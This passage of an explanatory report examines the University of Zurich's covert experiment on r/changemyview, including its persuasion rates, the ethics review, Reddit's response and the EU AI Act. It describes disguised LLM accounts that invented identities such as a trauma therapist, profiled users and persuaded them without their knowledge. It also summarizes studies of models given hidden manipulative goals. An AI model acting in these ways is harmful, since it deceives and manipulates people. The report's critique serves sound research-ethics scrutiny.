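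The final totals suggest that the worst case may be close to the truth. The Decoder reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments in the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%, or 2.8 times the human baseline. If the same rate held for the 1,061 posts in the abstract, they produced about 82 deltas. The abstract's rates imply that about 70 of these came from the 478 posts that the team kept, which leaves about 12 for the 583 that it dropped, a rate of about 2%.

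This estimate is rough, because no source explains how the two sets of counts fit together. Timing probably explains part of the gap. The abstract describes the experiment as ongoing and credits the accounts with over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The team later claimed over 20,000 upvotes in a statement quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But the abstract already covers a period running into March 2025, and posting another 722 comments at 10 to 15 a day would have taken at least seven weeks.

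Repeated comments in the same threads don't explain the gap either, since Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,515 threads for their 1,532 comments. Their archive covers 33 accounts, so it must include some that Reddit had shadow-banned. If the total of 1,783 also includes comments from shadow-banned accounts, some of those comments were invisible and could not have earned a delta. The rate for visible comments would then be higher than 7.7%, and the rate for the dropped posts would be higher than 2%.

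### Whether an "unaware setting was necessary"

The team argued that earlier research had studied people, often paid, in artificial settings. It said that experiments with consent lack ecological validity, meaning that their results may not carry over to ordinary life. Such experiments can't show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be with bad actors, so the team concluded that "an unaware setting was necessary".

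This point has some merit. People on r/changemyview chose their own topics, defended views they really held and had no researcher to please, unlike a paid participant who spends 15 minutes on a topic that a researcher picked.

Users of r/changemyview had invited others to try to change their minds, but they didn't know that they were in a study, that an AI was writing, that it had sometimes profiled them, or that its life story was false. Someone who meets a disguised political campaign on an ordinary forum hasn't invited persuasion and may be much harder to persuade. The experiment is therefore a less realistic test of bad actors than the team suggested.

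OpenAI had already used the forum without involving its users. For a test reported in its January 2025 *o3 mini system card*, the company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then rated how persuasive each reply was, from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, a random reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of outscoring a random human one.

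The moderators cited this as the more ethical design. No original poster ever saw an AI reply, so the study can't show that a reply would have changed the poster's mind. An evaluator may admire an argument for a conclusion they already accept. OpenAI's 80% to 90% should not be compared with the Zurich team's 99th percentile, because OpenAI compared single replies and the Zurich team compared success rates over many comments.

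Experiments with consent can measure changes of mind directly while still hiding much from participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. All had agreed to take part, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. On UK policy questions, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised almost 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers.

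Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with participants five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The Zurich team could not easily have followed up with strangers on Reddit, and a count of deltas would not have shown this decline.

These results make it more plausible that the Zurich accounts were persuasive, but they don't confirm it. In Hackenburg's chats, AI had the advantage of writing long replies almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. On r/changemyview, the typical AI comment had 226 words, and humans could take as long as they liked to write theirs. If the Zurich accounts had a large advantage there, it probably came from something else, such as the choice among 16 drafts or the invented identities. Hackenburg and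 colleagues acknowledge that their participants had chosen to take part and that other people may respond differently.

Researchers have also studied deception with consent. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had LLMs talk to 3,996 Americans and argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. In the first study, a model with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Afterwards the researchers told the misled participants about the deception, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. These participants' belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI, so the study is weak evidence about disguised ones. But the researchers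 debriefed the people they deceived, whereas someone who had read an invented rape story on r/changemyview would have had to come across the moderators' announcement to learn that it was false.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, examined hidden motives more directly. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden goal, such as making the person more dependent on it, and in some it had a profile of the person. The researchers measured participants' beliefs before and after, and debriefed everyone. Participants filled in the profile questionnaire themselves, so the study didn't reproduce the profiling of people from their old posts without their knowledge.

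Unlike these experiments, the Zurich study observed people who were arguing on a forum for their own reasons and didn't know they were being studied. A covert test may be the only way to observe that situation fully. As a compromise, the researchers could have asked regular posters to accept AI replies at unannounced times over several months. The posters would have known about the study but not which comments belonged to it. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first. The moderators also said they would have refused the Zurich team's plan, so they might well have refused the compromise too. Their refusal would have made the study impossible on that forum, but it would not have shown that secrecy was scientifically necessary.

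The Zurich team had no openly labelled AI accounts to compare with its disguised ones, so its experiment could not show whether secrecy affected the results. The team told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible", but according to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes a study that did include an openly labelled account, though it also lacked informed consent. Its accounts gave awards to Reddit users. One introduced itself as a bot, while another ran the same automated procedure but posed as a human fan of the site.

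## The moderators' complaint and the failures of review in Zurich

The faculty ethics committee considered the Reddit experiment about seven months before it began and gave advice that anticipated much of the later criticism. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it.

### From the application to the announcement

In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich asked the committee to review a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". Only one of the studies would use AI bots in online forums. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Full compliance would have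 prevented the experiment as it was run, because r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI comments.

The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. The accounts posted on the forum from November 2024 until March 2025. Jaidka and Ahmed date the team's first message to the moderators to 17 March, after the experiment had ended. The team called the message "part of a disclosure step" in a study that the university's IRB had approved, and gave the approval number 24.04.01. The team apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it.

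The moderators filed an ethics complaint and gave the university time to respond before they told the forum's users. They published their announcement on 26 April, 40 days after the team's message. The announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduced, lists their demands and summarizes the reply from the chair of the faculty ethics committee.

| The moderators' demand | The reply, as the moderators reported it |
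|---|---|
| Advise against publication and do everything possible to prevent it | The committee has no legal power to stop publication, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate |
| Review how the study got approval and whether proper oversight continued | A careful investigation had taken place, and the principal investigator had received a formal warning |
| State the university's position publicly and apologize to users | No apology |
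| Commit to stronger oversight of AI experiments on people | The committee would adopt stricter scrutiny |
| Make researchers get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users | The committee would coordinate with communities before experimental studies |

Coordinating with a community is a weaker promise than requiring its permission. The moderators complained that nobody had addressed their concerns in substance.

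On the question of publication, the university argued that the project had produced "important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal". The chair also passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". Neither the team nor the university could have learned this from the people affected, most of whom did not yet know about the experiment. The moderators argued that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without asking, and that blocking the paper was a reasonable penalty.

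### Reddit's threat, the apology and the university's changing account

On 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote on the forum that the team's conduct was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He added that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing unspecified "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. A spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward. This fits the shadow-banning of 21 of the 34 accounts, but Lee acknowledged that Reddit had not known about the experiment.

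The team at first defended the study, telling the forum that "every decision" had followed principles of ethical conduct, user safety and transparency, Ho reported. It also maintained that the committee had approved its approach and acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. By 29 April, however, it had decided not to publish. In Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025), the journalist Tom Bartlett described an apology in early May and a promise not to run such an experiment again. The team also permanently stopped using the dataset. Its apology was "full and deeply felt", but it was for "the discomfort that the study may have caused", and the team still described the study as carried out in good faith.

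The university's statements are hard to reconcile. The chair's reply reported a completed investigation and a warning, treating the experiment as a university matter. On 28 April, Retraction Watch described the university as standing by its approval. A day later, a spokesperson said that the authorities would "now investigate" in detail. The university also declined to identify "the department where the research took place", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It later told Swissinfo that no Zurich researchers or students were engaged in the project when it ran, and that the researchers were responsible.

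These statements could all be true. The principal investigator who received the warning may have been a different person from the lead researcher who left, or the warning may have concerned the preparation of the study. But the university has not publicly explained whom it warned or why. Its later account also distances it from an experiment over which Reddit was threatening legal action.

The team's claim of approval is also doubtful. The university told reporters what the committee had advised, but not whether its opinion was positive, negative, or conditionally positive. If it was conditionally positive, "approved" was loosely accurate but left out the conditions, at least one of which the team had broken. The moderators, who run an English-language forum, could easily have taken an "IRB approval number" to mean the binding clearance that an American board gives.

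### Where the review failed

The committee's inability to enforce its advice is the best-documented failure, because the university itself described it. Committee assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding", its spokesperson told several outlets. The committee had correctly identified the main problems with the study, but it couldn't make the researchers fix them. The team told participants nothing while the experiment ran, and it admitted breaking the forum's rules. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the invented identities also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

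The moderators also objected to the form of the application. They quoted the researchers as referring to a provision for group applications "even when the specifics of each study are not fully defined". The university confirmed that one project covered four studies, but the evidence for the provision is the moderators' quotation, and the application is not public. The committee couldn't have known every detail that mattered, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July, all after the April review.

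The moderators' allegation that the researchers changed the study without consulting the committee again is more serious, if true. They say the committee had authorized "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments". The university has not publicly confirmed this. Retraction Watch found it unclear whether the researchers had changed their approach after the committee's opinion, or why. The allegation is plausible because the finished experiment had moved well away from value-based political discourse. For example, one of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce defends the seasoning of Costco's chicken.

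Profiling also raises privacy questions that an application about value-based arguments might not have raised. The team prompted an LLM to act as "an expert investigator specializing in online profiling". Even if the moderators are right, the team broke only the committee's soft rule that project leaders "should" file amendments.

The university is the only source for the change of affiliation. If its account is correct, the study began under a leader who no longer worked there and relied on an opinion from an institution that had lost most of its control over the project. In its statements, the university does not mention a new review elsewhere. Yet in March 2025, after the university had by its own account stopped being responsible for the study, the team still introduced itself to the moderators as researchers from the University of Zurich and cited the university's approval.

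The forum had no say before the experiment. The committee advised following the platform's rules, but the university's summary of the advice doesn't mention asking the moderators, and the team did not contact them, so they could complain only after the data had been collected.

Ordinary consent rules focus on individuals and can miss harm to a group. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if users stopped trusting that they were talking to people. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include consultation with communities and an explicit ban on impersonating identities in debate forums. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, looked for lessons in medical trials that deliberately expose healthy volunteers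 to disease. In such trials, public engagement should be proportionate to the risk and to the study's relevance to the public.

Giving moderators a veto would have drawbacks. They are volunteers whom most users did not choose, and some might refuse a study because it could embarrass them. These are good reasons not to require their permission for every analysis of public posts, but much weaker ones when researchers want to break a forum's rules to intervene in its conversations.

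Finally, no outside reviewer saw what the models would write. The models replied to posts that didn't exist in April 2024, so a committee could at best have examined prompts and sample output from earlier models. Only members of the team, who wanted the experiment to succeed, checked the comments. In the medical trials that Sen and colleagues describe, the ethics committee keeps monitoring safety reports and departures from the protocol while the trial runs. Someone outside the team who read the first fifty comments in November 2024 would very likely have noticed the invented identities when the experiment still had four months left.

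### Hurst's checks for a study without consent

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* what she would have checked on an ethics committee. A study without consent should carry only the risks of daily life, no other scientific method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth going without consent. Researchers must tell participants what happened and why as soon as possible afterwards, and let them withhold their data. They also need permission from whoever has authority in the community they study. Hurst compared the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers would seek before running a study in its classrooms.

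The experiment probably did not qualify as low-risk. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would have disqualified it, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, also rejected the "low risk" label and pointed to users' reactions as evidence of harm. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated, having joined the forum because it seemed "a safe human place". No one knows how many of the original posters suffered anything worse than annoyance.

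The team had a better case for rejecting alternative methods, since people who know they are in a study may react differently. But Sen and colleagues report a stricter standard from medicine, where researchers document their failed attempts to use other methods. In its public defence, the team offered only a general argument about artificial settings.

Dominique Sprumont, head of Vaud's cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". This is a little harsh, because the results are some evidence that disguised LLMs can win deltas. Still, before the researchers posted any comments, a reviewer could have pointed out that the study had no condition without invented personas.

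The debriefing was poor because the team informed the moderators but not the people it had experimented on. Those people had no chance to withhold their data before the team drafted its results. The team later abandoned the dataset, which had much the same effect as withholding everyone's data, but it did so only after a public outcry.

When asked what she would have decided at the time, Hurst said she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing with a chance to opt out, but she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. This is a fair defence of the Zurich committee on that point, but it also strengthens the argument for asking the moderators. They have said that they would have refused, so her requirement would have stopped the experiment even if no reviewer had guessed what the models would write.

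### The case for doing such research properly

The team's main defence was that people with bad intentions can already run persuasive bots in secret, and that society needs to know how well they work. Several critics agreed that the subject was important. MacGregor thought the researchers were well-meaning and "right about the existential challenges of AI", but had gone about the study in the wrong way. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, though she called informed consent a cornerstone of research ethics. But the researchers had decided for themselves that their topic was important enough to override both the committee's advice and the forum's rules.

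The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' right to study technology's effects on society, called the experiment plainly unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It thought the researchers had wronged the people they may have manipulated, the marginalized groups the AI impersonated, the forum, and other scientists who depend on public trust.

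The Coalition also argued that such scandals make legitimate research harder. It wrote that after Facebook's emotional contagion study and the Cambridge Analytica affair, companies cited fears of unethical research when they restricted outside researchers, but kept experimenting on their own users. It thought companies were probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under even less oversight. The Coalition gave no evidence for this, and secret experiments would be hard to count.

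It asked review boards, journal editors and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about AI research, and regulators and technology companies to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever runs them. It named Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act as an example of a law with such provisions. Disclosure rules like these would cover companies that no university committee reviews. But if experimenters had to disclose only after an experiment ended, participants still could not choose beforehand whether to take part.

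### Where matters stand in late 2026

The university does not appear to have published any findings from its internal investigation. In November 2025 the cantonal parliament debated the university's annual report for 2024, the year of the ethics application and the first AI comments. Members complained about undisclosed payments to professors and missing figures on sexual harassment, but approved the report by 173 votes to none. The Kantonsrat's *Teilprotokoll* (2025) records no mention of the Reddit study. This is weak evidence that the affair had faded from local politics, since the debate covered the whole university.

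Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo in 2025 that she had not opened a formal investigation. She was concerned about apparent profiling of users, but first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study, a question that also complicated ethical review. No heading in her annual report, datenschutz.ch's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, refers to the case, and there is no sign of a published decision.

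Reddit has not announced what it demanded, whether anyone complied or whether it sued. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated detection, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

It is also unclear whether the faculty ethics committee has kept its promise of stricter review. The Reddit experiment would not have met the debriefing and consent requirements in the committee's September 2025 guide for applicants, but those requirements may be older than the scandal. As far as is publicly known, the university has not announced a rule requiring researchers to consult a forum's moderators, or one making the committee's opinions binding.

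The European Union's AI Act probably would not have prohibited the Zurich study. Switzerland is outside the EU, though the Act can apply to foreign operators when people in the EU use their systems' output. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the Act prohibits purposefully manipulative AI techniques that materially distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. But the prohibition applies only when the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, which would be hard to prove for most debates on r/changemyview.

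The Act also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But as adopted in 2024, it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Zurich team could have argued that its software qualified, although the commercial models inside it did not. A separate exemption, for research and testing before a system reaches the market, does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests, but only of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. A bot that argues with strangers on a forum would not normally count as high-risk.
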